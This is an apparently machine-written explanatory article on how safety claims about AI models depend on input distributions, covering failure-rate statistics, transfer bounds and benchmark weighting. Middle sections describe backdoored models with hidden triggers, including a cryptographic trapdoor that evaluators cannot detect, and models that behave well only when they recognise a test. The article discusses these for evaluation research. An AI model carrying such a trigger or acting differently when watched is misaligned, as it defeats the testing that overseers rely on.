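# The Input Distribution Behind Claims About AI Model Safety

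## What an input distribution is and why a safety claim needs one

An input distribution assigns a probability to each input that an AI model might receive. For a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply, an input is a prompt, such as a question, a document with instructions attached, or a whole conversation up to the user's latest message. Some prompts arrive thousands of times a day, while most possible prompts never arrive. The distribution gives more frequent prompts higher probabilities, and all the probabilities add up to one.

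A safety claim needs an input distribution because a model's behaviour varies from prompt to prompt. "The model is safe" is incomplete until someone specifies the inputs, just as "the bridge is strong enough" is incomplete until someone specifies the load. A developer who calls a model safe may mean that ordinary customers almost never get a harmful answer, while a security researcher may mean that nobody can extract one by trying. One of these claims can be true while the other is false.

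Engineers in older fields usually write down the conditions in which a system will operate. McDermid, Jia and Habli point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car means particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. Safety work on the most advanced AI models typically looks instead at dangers that are not tied to any one application, such as instructions for making bombs.

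Software reliability researchers call the pattern of use the operational profile. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, define it as a probability distribution over inputs that reflects how often each occurs in actual operation. They stress that the same software can be much more reliable for one group of users than for another. They also distinguish reliability from safety, because a system that rarely fails is still unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic. A safety claim therefore also needs a definition of failure.

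### One bad string in 141 trillion

Suppose a model accepts only strings of ten lower-case letters, of which there are 26^10, or about 141 trillion. It does something harmful on exactly one of them, say "qzvkfwxjtb", and behaves perfectly on all the others. The *failure set*, meaning the inputs on which the model does the harmful thing, has a single member. The *failure rate* is the probability of failure under a named input distribution, and it depends heavily on the choice of distribution.

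Under the *uniform distribution*, every input in a defined space is equally likely. The failure rate is then 1 in 26^10, or about 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁵.

The *deployment distribution* consists of the inputs the released model will receive, with their frequencies. People do not type letters at random. If the bad string is a product code that someone enters once in every 10 million prompts, the failure rate is 10⁻⁷, about 14 million times the rate under the uniform distribution.

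An *adversarial distribution* consists of inputs that a person or an automated search has chosen in order to make the model fail. If an attacker knows a string that always makes the model fail and sends only that string, the failure rate is 1.

| Source of the prompts | Failure rate | At 100 million prompts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw, all strings equally likely | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | one failure in about 3,900 years |
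| Ordinary users | 10⁻⁷ | ten failures a day |
| Attacker who knows the string | 1 | a failure whenever the attacker likes |

A hundred million prompts a day is a reasonable assumption. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University article *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, ordinary users of the ten-letter model would encounter 250 failures a day.

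A *worst-case claim* is a claim that no input in a stated set causes failure, however unlikely the input. One example is the claim that no ten-letter string makes the model fail, which is false here even though the failure rate under the uniform distribution is tiny. A worst-case claim needs no probabilities, but it does need a stated set, because a proof about ten-letter strings does not cover strings of eleven letters.

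The model is the same in every row of the table. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that harm rates in real measurements also depend on more than the model. They depend on the procedure for drawing out harmful answers, the rule for scoring them, the assumed attacker and how the evaluators sample. Changing any of these changes the rate, even if the model stays the same.

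### Tests, triggers and what counts as one input

The *reference distribution* is the input distribution that a safety claim is about, whether or not anyone has stated it. The *test distribution* consists of the inputs in an evaluation and how often each one appears. The two often differ on purpose. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from the AI company OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the usual test prompts as "a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs", because evaluators pick prompts that are likely to produce failures. This is a sensible way to find faults but a poor way to learn how often customers will encounter them.

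A distribution's *support* is the set of inputs to which it gives more than zero probability. If a test set of a thousand strings lacks the bad string, "qzvkfwxjtb", that string is outside the test's support, and rerunning the test will never find it. Drawing at random from all 141 trillion strings puts the bad string in the support, but in practice the draws are very unlikely to find it.

In a real model, the failure set probably contains more than one exact string. It may include every prompt with a certain phrase, date or format. An input feature that switches on an otherwise absent behaviour is called a *trigger*.

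Signs that a prompt comes from a test can have a similar effect. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled traditional evaluations, made up mostly of synthetic examples, as evaluations almost 100 percent of the time. It labelled real user traffic as an evaluation 5.4 percent of the time. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its behaviour depends on a feature that most deployment prompts lack, and a longer test with the same feature will not expose the problem.

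Assigning probabilities to inputs requires first deciding what counts as one input. Software with a memory may fail because of something that happened many steps earlier, so, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note, an "input" can mean the entire sequence since the last restart. Williams and colleagues count a conversation up to and including one user message as one input. The choice changes the failure rate, since 1 in 100,000 per message is roughly 1 in 10,000 per ten-message conversation.

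No one writes down a probability for every possible prompt. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a study of systems that combine several language models, sorts inputs into classes of similar difficulty and gives each class a probability. The overall failure rate is the average of the class rates, weighted by those probabilities. For example, a hypothetical model might fail on one general question in a million and one medical question in a thousand. If medical questions make up 1 percent of traffic, the overall rate is about 1.1 in 100,000. In a clinic where they make up half, the rate is about 5 in 10,000, which is about 45 times higher.

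### How far the context reaches beyond the input

Some critics think a safety claim needs more context than a list of prompts. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, with few exceptions, a safety question is meaningful only after someone specifies where and how people will use the model. Their best example is the phishing email, a message that lures its reader to a malicious web page. The email's text can be entirely ordinary because the harm comes from the linked page, which the model has no access to. A marketer and a fraudster could send the same prompt and get the same reply, so no weighting of prompts can separate the harmful case from the harmless one.

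They allow exceptions for outputs that are objectionable however they are used, such as sexual abuse material involving children. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts a number of their points but argues that building protection into the model itself sometimes makes sense. The two sides disagree mainly about where to put defences. Whichever side is right, how often a given model produces a forbidden output still depends on what people send it. A safety claim therefore needs an input distribution, though for misuse such as phishing an input distribution is not enough.

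### Chance in the input and chance in the output

The ten-letter model is deterministic, which means it always gives the same reply to the same string. Chat models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Whether a chat model fails therefore depends on two chance events, which prompt it receives and which reply it generates to that prompt.

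Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, isolate the chance in the input. They fix a formally specified input distribution, make the model deterministic by always taking its top-ranked output, and ask for the probability that a random input leads to a particular output. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do the reverse. They hold one prompt fixed and ask for the probability that a reply to it is harmful. Write D(x) for the probability that input x arrives and q(x) for the probability that the reply to x is harmful. The two combine as

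failure rate under D = Σ D(x) · q(x), summed over all inputs x.

In the ten-letter example, q(x) is 1 for the bad string and 0 for every other string. Suppose instead that the bad string produces harm only one time in a hundred. Ordinary users now meet one failure every ten days instead of ten a day. The change hinders the attacker much less, because submitting the string 300 times gives a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

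Angell and colleagues measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it samples only one reply per prompt. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without the wording tricks known as jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely reply to each request, 1.6 percent of the requests got a harmful reply. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each, 74 percent got at least one harmful reply. One harmful reply in 10,000 is enough for a request to count, so the 74 percent is not a failure rate. It also depends on the automated judge that labels the replies, and the researchers acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flagged an average of one reply in 10,000, its errors alone would make about 63 percent of requests count.

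The same study shows that q(x) can change sharply between similar inputs. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering harmfully. Of 25 paraphrases, the one most likely to get a harmful answer asked how such beliefs can be "most potently spread", and its estimate was 19 percent. An evaluation that contains only the original wording doesn't measure how the model responds to other phrasings of the same request.

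For models with random output, a worst-case claim needs a threshold, such as a one-in-a-million limit on the chance of a harmful reply to any input in the set. It also needs to specify settings such as temperature. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ties each failure probability to a particular model, prompt and temperature, and observes that most safety benchmarks run each prompt once, often at temperature zero. Such a test may not distinguish a model that always refuses from one that sometimes complies.

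### The rule of three

A *null result* is a test in which no failure appeared. It limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, but does not show that the rate is zero. If the failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, known as the rule of three.

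Medical researchers use the rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper, recommends it for samples larger than 30 and adds that one should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked. The same arithmetic applies to AI. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a model that failed on none of them could still have a failure rate of up to about 0.6 percent, or one in 170.

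The bound holds only for the test distribution. Suppose evaluators of the ten-letter model sample a million prompts from real user traffic, where the true failure rate is one in ten million. The chance that they see no failure is about 90 percent, which fits OpenAI's remark that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a million-sample run. If they see none, the rule gives an upper bound of three in a million. That bound is correct for these users, but the attacker's failure rate is 1, which is more than 300,000 times higher than the bound.

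Now suppose the evaluators draw their million strings uniformly. They will almost certainly see no failure, and they get the same bound. The bound also holds for ordinary users, but only by luck. If users sent the bad string once in every thousand prompts, the uniform test would still almost certainly find no failure, and the bound would be badly wrong for them. Applying a bound from one distribution to another requires a further assumption about how much they differ. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) predicts how risk grows with the number of queries, and it states that its predictions do not cover a change in the kind of queries.

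It also matters whether the samples are independent. Ten thousand replies to one prompt can bound q(x) for that prompt, but they are not ten thousand draws from the input distribution. Broadwater warns that even repeated replies may be correlated through shared model state or the servers that run the model. If they are, the calculated uncertainty is too small.

### The inputs behind each kind of evidence

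A fixed set of test prompts covers the prompts someone wrote or collected, usually with equal weight on each. Replayed conversations cover what a sample of earlier users sent to an earlier model. Williams and colleagues, for example, left out business customers and any conversation with a file attached. Red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model fail, covers the inputs those attackers thought of or found by searching. Statistical estimates of failures too rare to observe cover whatever distribution the researchers specified, including parts of it where nobody has yet seen a failure. Estimates under the uniform distribution cover every input in a defined space, and for text most of that space is gibberish that no user would send. Interpretability research, the study of a model's internal workings, covers the inputs on which researchers recorded those workings. Formal verification,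 mathematical proof about a program's behaviour, covers every input in a stated set, however unlikely, and none outside it.

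## What can be proved when testing and use differ

Applying the result of a clean test to real users requires an assumption about how much testing and use differ. To state such assumptions exactly, let Q be the test distribution, P the deployment distribution and A the failure set. Then Q(A) is the failure rate in testing and P(A) is the failure rate in use. Two short inequalities connect these two rates.

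### The ratio bound and the distance bound

Suppose that no input is more than M times as likely in use as in testing. Then P(x) ≤ M · Q(x) for every input x, and adding this up over the failure set gives the ratio bound:

P(A) ≤ M · Q(A).

The other inequality uses the *total variation distance*, TV(P, Q). Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define it as the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of inputs. A distance of 0.2 means that no topic, language or other category of input is more than 20 percentage points commoner in use than in testing. The failure set is one such category, which gives the distance bound:

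P(A) ≤ Q(A) + TV(P, Q).

Suppose evaluators draw 3,000 independent inputs from Q and see no failures. By the rule of three, Q(A) is at most 0.1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If M is 50, the failure rate in use is at most 5 percent. If instead they know only that the distance is 0.2, that limit is 20.1 percent.

More testing lowers the ratio bound but hardly changes the distance bound. After 300,000 tests with no failures, the ratio bound falls to 0.05 percent, while the distance bound is still just above 20 percent. At a distance of 0.2, a fifth of real traffic could consist of inputs that Q never produces, and more draws from Q can't test those inputs.

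Such a value might come from the clinic in the previous section, where medical questions are 50 times as common as in general traffic. If the mix of medical questions is the same in both places, and so is the mix of general ones, M is exactly 50. The hypothetical model's failure rate rose about 45-fold, just within the bound. For the ten-letter model, users send the bad string 14 million times as often as a uniform draw produces it, so M is at least 14 million. A million uniform tests without a failure then limit the failure rate in use only to 4,200 percent, which is useless because no rate can exceed 100 percent.

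The test itself gives neither M nor the distance, so someone has to estimate both from knowledge of deployment. Kaur measured a clear gap between two public benchmarks and a sample of real chat traffic. Replaying past conversations is one way to narrow such a gap. M is especially hard to estimate because it is a maximum over all inputs, including prompts too rare to appear in any sample of traffic.

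### Inputs the test never draws

If users send even one input that has zero probability under Q, the ratio of P to Q on that input is infinite and the ratio bound no longer applies. A cleverer inequality would not fix this. Suppose two models behave perfectly on every input in Q's support, but outside it one still behaves perfectly and the other always fails. Every test drawn from Q gives the same results for both. If the test is in English and all the users write in Portuguese, one model has a failure rate of zero in use and the other a failure rate of 100 percent.

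Kaur gives the general form of the argument. A failure set can have probability near 0 under Q and near 1 under P, so without an assumption linking the two distributions, a null result puts no upper limit on harm in use. An evaluator who knows that only 1 percent of users write in Portuguese can set a limit. If M is 50 for the English prompts, the failure rate in use is at most 5 + 1 = 6 percent. The extra 1 percent comes from knowledge of the users, not from the test.

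Both bounds also assume that A is the same set in testing and in use. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) describes this as a stationarity assumption, usually left implicit, that the model follows the same or nearly the same policy in both settings. Evaluation awareness seems to violate this assumption. We can preserve it by treating any sign of a test, such as an obviously invented company name, as part of the input. But if every test prompt contains such a sign and no real prompt does, the real prompts lie outside Q's support.

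Even the 0.1 percent limit on Q(A) depends on the rule of three's assumption that the test inputs are new to the model. If developers trained the model on those 3,000 prompts, perhaps by accident, it may behave well on them and badly on the rest of Q. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) considers tests where the model may have seen every test input and the evaluator sees only its outputs on those inputs. Apart from trivial cases, such a test works only when a fairly small number of inputs carries most of Q's probability, because the test can then cover most of that probability directly. A transit agency's chatbot may come close to meeting this condition. Its users keep asking the price of a monthly pass, and the answer they get matters however often the question appeared in training. Open-ended conversation is further from meeting it, although Talwar cites a finding that over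 30 percent of real ChatGPT prompts fall into 66 kinds of task. That helps only if good behaviour on one prompt carries over to others of the same kind.

### A trigger that is rare in testing and common in use

The transfer bounds apply to evaluators who know something about P. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyzes how badly an evaluator can go wrong without that knowledge. "Black-box" means the evaluator sees the model's outputs but not its internal workings.

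The model computes a hidden yes-or-no variable from each input. If the variable is "no", the model gives exactly the output a safe model would give, and if it is "yes", because the input contains a trigger, the model does harm. Inputs with the trigger have probability at most ε (epsilon) in testing and at least δ (delta) in use. Srivastava's examples include a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow but whose owner lives where it snows all the time. L is the difference in average harm between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

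A *passive* evaluator draws m independent inputs from Q, looks at the outputs and estimates the average harm in use. Srivastava proves that, whatever method the evaluator uses, the expected error is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

for the safe model or for the unsafe one. Take δ = 0.1, L = 1, ε = 10⁻⁵ and m = 10,000, and let the safe model do no harm at all. The reasoning goes as follows.

1. Each test input misses the trigger with probability 0.99999. All 10,000 miss it with probability 0.99999^10,000, or about 0.905.
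2. When all of them miss, the safe and the unsafe model produce identical records, so the evaluator has to give both the same estimate.
3. The true answers are 0 for the safe model and 0.1 for the unsafe one. Any single estimate has errors on the two that add up to at least 0.1.

The formula gives 0.025 × 0.905, or about 0.023. Srivastava's constant of 1/4 is valid, but it can be raised to 1/2 because, by step 3, the two errors average at least 0.05 whenever the tests miss the trigger. The bound then rises to 0.045. An evaluator who runs no tests and always answers 0.05 is wrong by exactly 0.05, so ten thousand tests improve the worst-case error by at most half a percentage point.

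The two transfer bounds do no better on this example. Ten thousand clean tests limit Q(A) to 0.03 percent, but M is at least δ/ε = 10,000, so the ratio bound is at least 300 percent. If the total variation distance is 0.1, the distance bound is 10.03 percent. That is almost exactly the unsafe model's true rate, so the distance bound is nearly tight.

More testing eventually finds the trigger. The first hit takes 100,000 draws on average, and about 300,000 draws give a 95 percent chance of at least one hit.

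The assumption that the evaluator knows nothing about deployment matters most, more than the restriction to outputs. If the trigger appears in 10 percent of real prompts, an evaluator who sees just 30 of them has a 96 percent chance of seeing it at least once. The proof also requires the unsafe model to imitate the safe one perfectly whenever the trigger is absent. Srivastava acknowledges that these are worst-case constructions and that the theorems do not show that ordinary trained models hide behaviour in this way.

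### Choosing the queries, and hiding the trigger behind a secret

Real evaluators do not only sample. They follow up on suspicious answers and invent new prompts. For these *adaptive* evaluators Srivastava picks the trigger set at random, using a hash function, a rule that assigns each input a number that looks random. Every possible input has probability ε of being in the set. However cleverly the evaluator chooses the next prompt, it hits the trigger with probability ε, and m prompts hit it at least once with probability at most mε. The lower bound on the error becomes

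(εL/4)(1 − mε).

With the same numbers as before, this is 0.00000225, ten thousand times smaller than the passive bound, because δ has dropped out. A set chosen at random has an expected probability of ε under every distribution, including the deployment distribution, so on average this trigger is as rare in use as in testing. The result is true of a model that hardly ever does harm, so it is much less alarming than the passive result.

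The theorem as stated also leaves out an exception. If all users send the same input and the evaluator tries it, the evaluator learns the harm in use with zero error. The argument holds only if real use is spread over many more inputs than the evaluator can try.

The gap becomes large again when the deployment inputs depend on a secret the evaluator doesn't have. In Srivastava's cryptographic construction, each input is a message together with a code, and the model does harm when the code passes a secret check against the message. Whoever supplies the inputs in deployment holds a *trapdoor*, information that makes it easy to compute a valid code for any message, so every input in use triggers the harm and δ is 1. A random 128-bit code passes with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so an evaluator without the trapdoor could query the model for years and see only safe answers.

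The published proof assumes that the function behind the check is one-way, meaning that nobody without the trapdoor can run it in reverse, but this isn't quite enough. In RSA, the best-known function of this kind, 1 always maps to 1, so an evaluator could pass the check under every key by trying the message 1 with the code 1. The proof needs a check whose valid pairs nobody can guess without the secret. Cryptographers believe some existing functions have this property, so the conclusion still holds under this stronger assumption.

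This case is sabotage rather than bad luck, because someone has to build the check into the model and someone has to send the codes. But no amount of prompting can remedy such a backdoor.

### What access to the internals adds

Srivastava's last theorem applies when the evaluator has a *probe*, a detector that reads the model's internal activity and reports whether the hidden variable is "yes". The probe's quality γ (gamma) is its accuracy on inputs with the trigger plus its accuracy on inputs without it, minus 1, so a coin flip scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. With such a probe, (18/(γ²e²)) · ln(12/η) samples are enough to estimate the harm in use to within e, with a probability of error of at most η. If the probe is right 90 percent of the time on both kinds of input, about 1.5 million samples are enough to estimate the harm to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence.

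These have to include samples from deployment, which the passive and adaptive evaluators never had. An evaluator who has them doesn't need the probe, because running the model on deployment inputs and averaging the observed harm reaches the same precision with about 18,400 samples, by Hoeffding's inequality, which Srivastava also uses. The comparison therefore mostly shows the value of knowing P and does not isolate the value of looking inside the model.

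The theorem's correction for the probe's mistakes also contains an error. Suppose the trigger appears in 10 percent of inputs and always causes harm, and the probe is again 90 percent accurate both on inputs with the trigger and on inputs without it. The published formula then estimates the harm on trigger inputs at 0.56 instead of 1. A probe run only on inputs without the trigger cannot detect it. Internal access could still help in a way the theorem does not model, if it let researchers find the trigger in the model's parameters without an input that contains it.

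### From one distribution to all of them

One way to deal with not knowing P is to make a claim that holds for every P, which is equivalent to a worst-case claim. If no input in a set causes failure, the failure rate is zero under every distribution on that set. Conversely, if even one input causes failure, the failure rate is 1 under the distribution that puts all its probability on that input. For models with random output, the highest failure rate under any distribution equals the highest failure probability q(x) of any single input, because an average cannot exceed its largest term. Kuhn and colleagues state the same equivalence for decision problems in general.

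A claim can also cover a chosen set of distributions, rather than one distribution or all of them. *Distributionally robust optimization* is the study of how to perform well under every distribution in such a set. The field goes back to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf of how many newspapers a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. A common choice of set today is every distribution within a fixed distance of a reference distribution, which here would be Q. If the distance is zero, the claim covers only Q. As the distance grows, the claim approaches the worst case, provided that the distance measure allows probability to move to any input in the space.

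The transfer bounds can be read as robust claims, which hold for every distribution in a set. Among all distributions within a total variation distance of 0.2 from Q, the worst one moves 20 percent of the probability from harmless inputs to a failing one. Among all distributions with a ratio of at most 50, the worst one concentrates on the 2 percent of test traffic where the model does worst. *Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) links sets with a capped ratio to conditional value-at-risk, a finance measure that averages the losses in the worst few percent of cases. An evaluator can estimate this measure from test data alone. With 10,000 test prompts and a cap of 50, the estimate is the average failure probability of the worst 200 prompts.

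The chi-square distance gives another limit. It is the average, under Q, of the squared difference between P(x)/Q(x) and 1. A formula in Kuhn and colleagues' survey implies that if this distance is at most r, then P(A) is at most Q(A) + √(r · Q(A) · (1 − Q(A))). The table compares the upper limits on the failure rate in use when testing finds no failures.

| Assumption about deployment | 3,000 clean tests | 300,000 clean tests |
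|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as the test | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Chi-square distance at most 1 | 3.3% | 0.32% |
| No input more than 50 times as likely | 5% | 0.05% |
| Total variation distance at most 0.2 | 20.1% | 20.001% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

The choice of distance determines which changes in the input distribution the claim covers. Sets based on chi-square or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another standard measure, contain only distributions that stay inside Q's support. They allow familiar prompts to become more common but exclude new ones. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) argues that such sets leave out too many relevant distributions. It favours the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Moving probability from a tested prompt to a new one therefore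 adds more distance the less similar the two prompts are. Both kinds of set remain in regular use, and *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) treats them as the canonical examples.

For language models, the Wasserstein approach needs a measure of how close two prompts are. Similar wording is a poor guide to similar behaviour, as Angell and colleagues showed by testing paraphrases. A robust claim would have to account for the model's behaviour on all nearby prompts, which a test on the original prompts does not measure. Choosing how large a set of distributions the guarantee should cover also requires a judgement about deployment. If P lies outside that set, the guarantee does not hold.

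### One distribution that stands in for the worst case

Li and Vitányi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, proved that under a single distribution, the universal distribution, the average running time of algorithms is as bad as the worst case. This theorem seems to offer a way around these difficulties.

Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string x and then stops, in a language where no program is the beginning of another. The *universal distribution* gives x a probability proportional to 2^(−K(x)). A million zeros get a high probability because a very short program prints them, while a million random digits get a tiny one because the program has to contain nearly all the digits.

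Li and Vitányi illustrate the theorem with Quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list. Its average running time on randomly shuffled lists of n items is proportional to n log n, but its simple form takes time proportional to n² on lists that are already sorted. Sorted lists are so rare under the uniform distribution that they don't affect the average. They are common under the universal distribution because they are easy to describe, so the average time under that distribution is also proportional to n².

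The proof uses the ratio bound's central idea. Let W be a distribution that, at each input length, puts all its weight on the first input on which the algorithm takes longest. W is computable because a program can find that input by trying every input of that length. For every computable distribution, there is a constant c such that no input is more than c times as likely under that distribution as under the universal distribution. The constant is about 2 to the power of the length of the shortest program for the computable distribution. Since W is computable, the slowest input has at least 1/c of the universal distribution's weight at its length. The average time under the universal distribution is therefore at least 1/c of the worst-case time.

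A test drawn from the universal distribution would have a finite M for every computable deployment distribution, so its support would cover any deployment that a program could simulate. The theorem also gives a reason to distrust uniform averages. A uniform draw almost never produces inputs with a simple pattern, which are often the ones that people send and the ones that cause trouble.

It fails as a recipe for safety testing, mainly because the constant c is too large. Computer scientists who study how running time grows with input length can ignore constant factors, but here c multiplies the bound on the failure rate. If the shortest program for a deployment distribution is only 100 bits long, c is about 10³⁰, and a useful bound would take more than 10³⁰ clean tests. A program that reproduced the traffic of a real chatbot would be far longer. The constant is again too large in the version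 of the proof that deals with failures, because the program that searches for the first failing input has to contain the model, with all its parameters, unless the failures have some shorter description. The universal distribution also doesn't favour failures without a pattern. Describing "qzvkfwxjtb" takes about 47 bits, so apart from a constant factor, it is no more likely than in a uniform draw of ten-letter strings.

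Nobody can sample from the universal distribution either, since no program can compute K(x) for every x. In *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions*, Antunes and Fortnow (2005) showed that a version limited to fast programs can be sampled if certain unproved but widely believed assumptions about hard problems are true. This version covers the distributions that a fast program can sample. That removes one obstacle in principle, but evaluators would still need to know how large the constant is for the people who will use the model.

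## Fixed sets of test prompts

Evaluators who cannot sample from the deployment distribution usually use a benchmark instead, which is a fixed list of prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. They run every prompt and report the share of replies that fail. The test distribution is then the list itself, with every prompt weighted equally. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 89 percent use fixed data and 81 percent test only for risks defined in advance.

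### How the prompts get their weights

HarmBench is a widely used set of harmful requests. To build it, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 condense the acceptable use policies of four AI companies into one summary. Guided by this summary, several of the researchers wrote requests that would break laws or widely held norms. They then dropped or rewrote requests that many people might make for good reasons, such as how to insert custom DNA into a virus. The students and researchers who might ask this plausibly far outnumber the attackers. The team also made many of the requests hard to satisfy with a search engine.

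These are sensible choices for testing whether models refuse, but none of them is based on an estimate of how often people send such requests. HarmBench has 400 text requests, and 100 of them ask for copyrighted books or lyrics, so a quarter of a model's overall text score depends on copyright, regardless of its share of real misuse. *JailbreakBench* (2024) has 100 requests balanced across ten categories, so a rare kind of misuse can count as much as a common one. Of the 100, 18 come from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench or the competition that preceded it, so some of the earlier choices carry over.

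Language model benchmarks in general often reuse items. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 of them in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 43 percent contain new handwritten items, 43 percent reuse items from other benchmarks and 31 percent contain items generated by a language model, with many combining several sources. The review describes the items in any benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible items, but only 17 percent of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their items.

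Removing duplicates also changes how much each kind of request counts in a test. *UniSAFE* (2026), a test for models that handle both text and images, collected harmful elements from company policies and reports of real incidents, added more with AI help, and removed near-duplicates. Removing them makes a test more varied but discards information about frequency, because a request that thousands of people make counts only once.

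If duplicates are left in a test set, a request that appears in ten near-copies accidentally gets ten times the weight of one that appears once. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that more than 45 percent of AdvBench's 520 prompts are near-identical to another prompt in the set. With a looser threshold for similarity, only about 11 percent had no close match, compared with nearly 94 percent of an equally large sample of school maths problems. AdvBench has nevertheless become a reference distribution through habit. For example, *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to estimate which parts of a model matter for safety, citing its "standardized and diverse distribution".

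Yu and colleagues show how much the weights can matter. In one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2 percent of requests about self-harm and 15.2 percent of requests for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. The researchers multiply these rates by each category's share of WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, where self-harm made up 0.05 percent of queries and sexual content 5.93 percent. The expected rate of failures involving self-harm is about one in 91,000 of all queries, compared with one in 111 for sexual content, a difference of about 800 times. The published results seem to use two swapped prevalences, so the figures here use the prevalence printed beside each category. The method still assumes that the benchmark's requests in each category are typical of what users ask.

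### What a clean sheet is worth

Kaur, who works at the API security company APIsec, calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model is either a riskier one, which fails on a fraction p of prompts like those in the benchmark, or a safer one, which fails half as often. The riskier model passes all n prompts with probability (1 − p)^n and the safer one with probability (1 − p/2)^n. Dividing the first by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*:

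Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

A clean result should multiply the odds that the model is the riskier one by Λ. For AdvBench's 520 prompts and a p of one in 1,000, Kaur gets a Λ of 0.77. Someone who began at even odds should lower their estimate of the chance that the model is the riskier one from 50 percent to 44 percent. The change is small partly because the two hypotheses are close together, but even if the safer model never failed, Λ would be 0.59.

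The table gives the results for 520 prompts, assuming even starting odds. Kaur uses the term *false certification* for cases where a model with failure rate p passes every prompt. The last column shows how many prompts are needed to keep the chance of this below 5 percent.

| Riskier model's failure rate | Chance it passes all 520 | Odds it is the riskier model, after no failures | The same odds, after one failure | Prompts needed |
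|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 0.77 | 1.54 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 0.97 | 1.95 | 29,956 |

AdvBench is large enough to rule out a failure rate of one in 100 on prompts like its own, but a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a better than even chance of passing. That rate is below the upper bound from the rule of three, which is 0.57 percent when calculated exactly.

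Kaur also finds that a run with no failures is stronger evidence than a single observed failure when p is high, and weaker when p is low. With 520 prompts, the two are equally strong when p is about one in 750. When p is one in 10,000, a run with no failures barely changes the odds, while a single failure nearly doubles them.

If the riskier model's failure rate is one in 100, it would fail about five times in 520 prompts, and the safer one two or three times. A single failure is then evidence for the safer model, though weaker evidence than no failures. Kaur notes this change of direction, which happens at a rate of about one in 375. A single failure counts against the model but carries less weight than no failures would only when the rate is between one in 750 and one in 375.

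Two theorems extend the argument to evaluators who can run only a limited number of prompts. They give a threshold failure rate above which that many clean prompts can shift the odds by the required factor and below which they can't. With at most 100,000 prompts, halving the odds requires a failure rate above about 1.4 in 100,000. A larger shift takes more prompts, and the shift an evaluator should require depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur imagines a regulator who starts at even odds and thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay. This regulator needs the odds to fall a hundredfold, which takes 915 clean prompts if the failure rate is one in 100 and 92,097 if it is one in 10,000.

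As Kaur says, the mathematics is elementary. Choosing p is difficult because nobody has a good estimate of it for the rarest and most serious harms, such as help with biological weapons. A stricter judge that counts borderline replies as failures raises p, which reduces the number of prompts needed.

### Prompts that pass or fail together

These calculations treat each prompt as a separate random draw. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual justification, which assumes that a benchmark's questions are a random sample from an infinite, unseen population of questions. The score then estimates the model's average over that population. For a safety benchmark, it's hard to know what the population is. The most natural reading is that it contains all the requests the benchmark's writers would have written by the same method, which are very different from the requests users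 send.

Nor do benchmark authors write each prompt from scratch. They may fill one template with different crimes, or paraphrase one request several times. If a model has learned to refuse anything that begins "Write a tutorial on how to", it will pass every prompt from that template, and the fiftieth pass adds almost nothing to the first. Statisticians call such groups clusters. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by the *design effect*,

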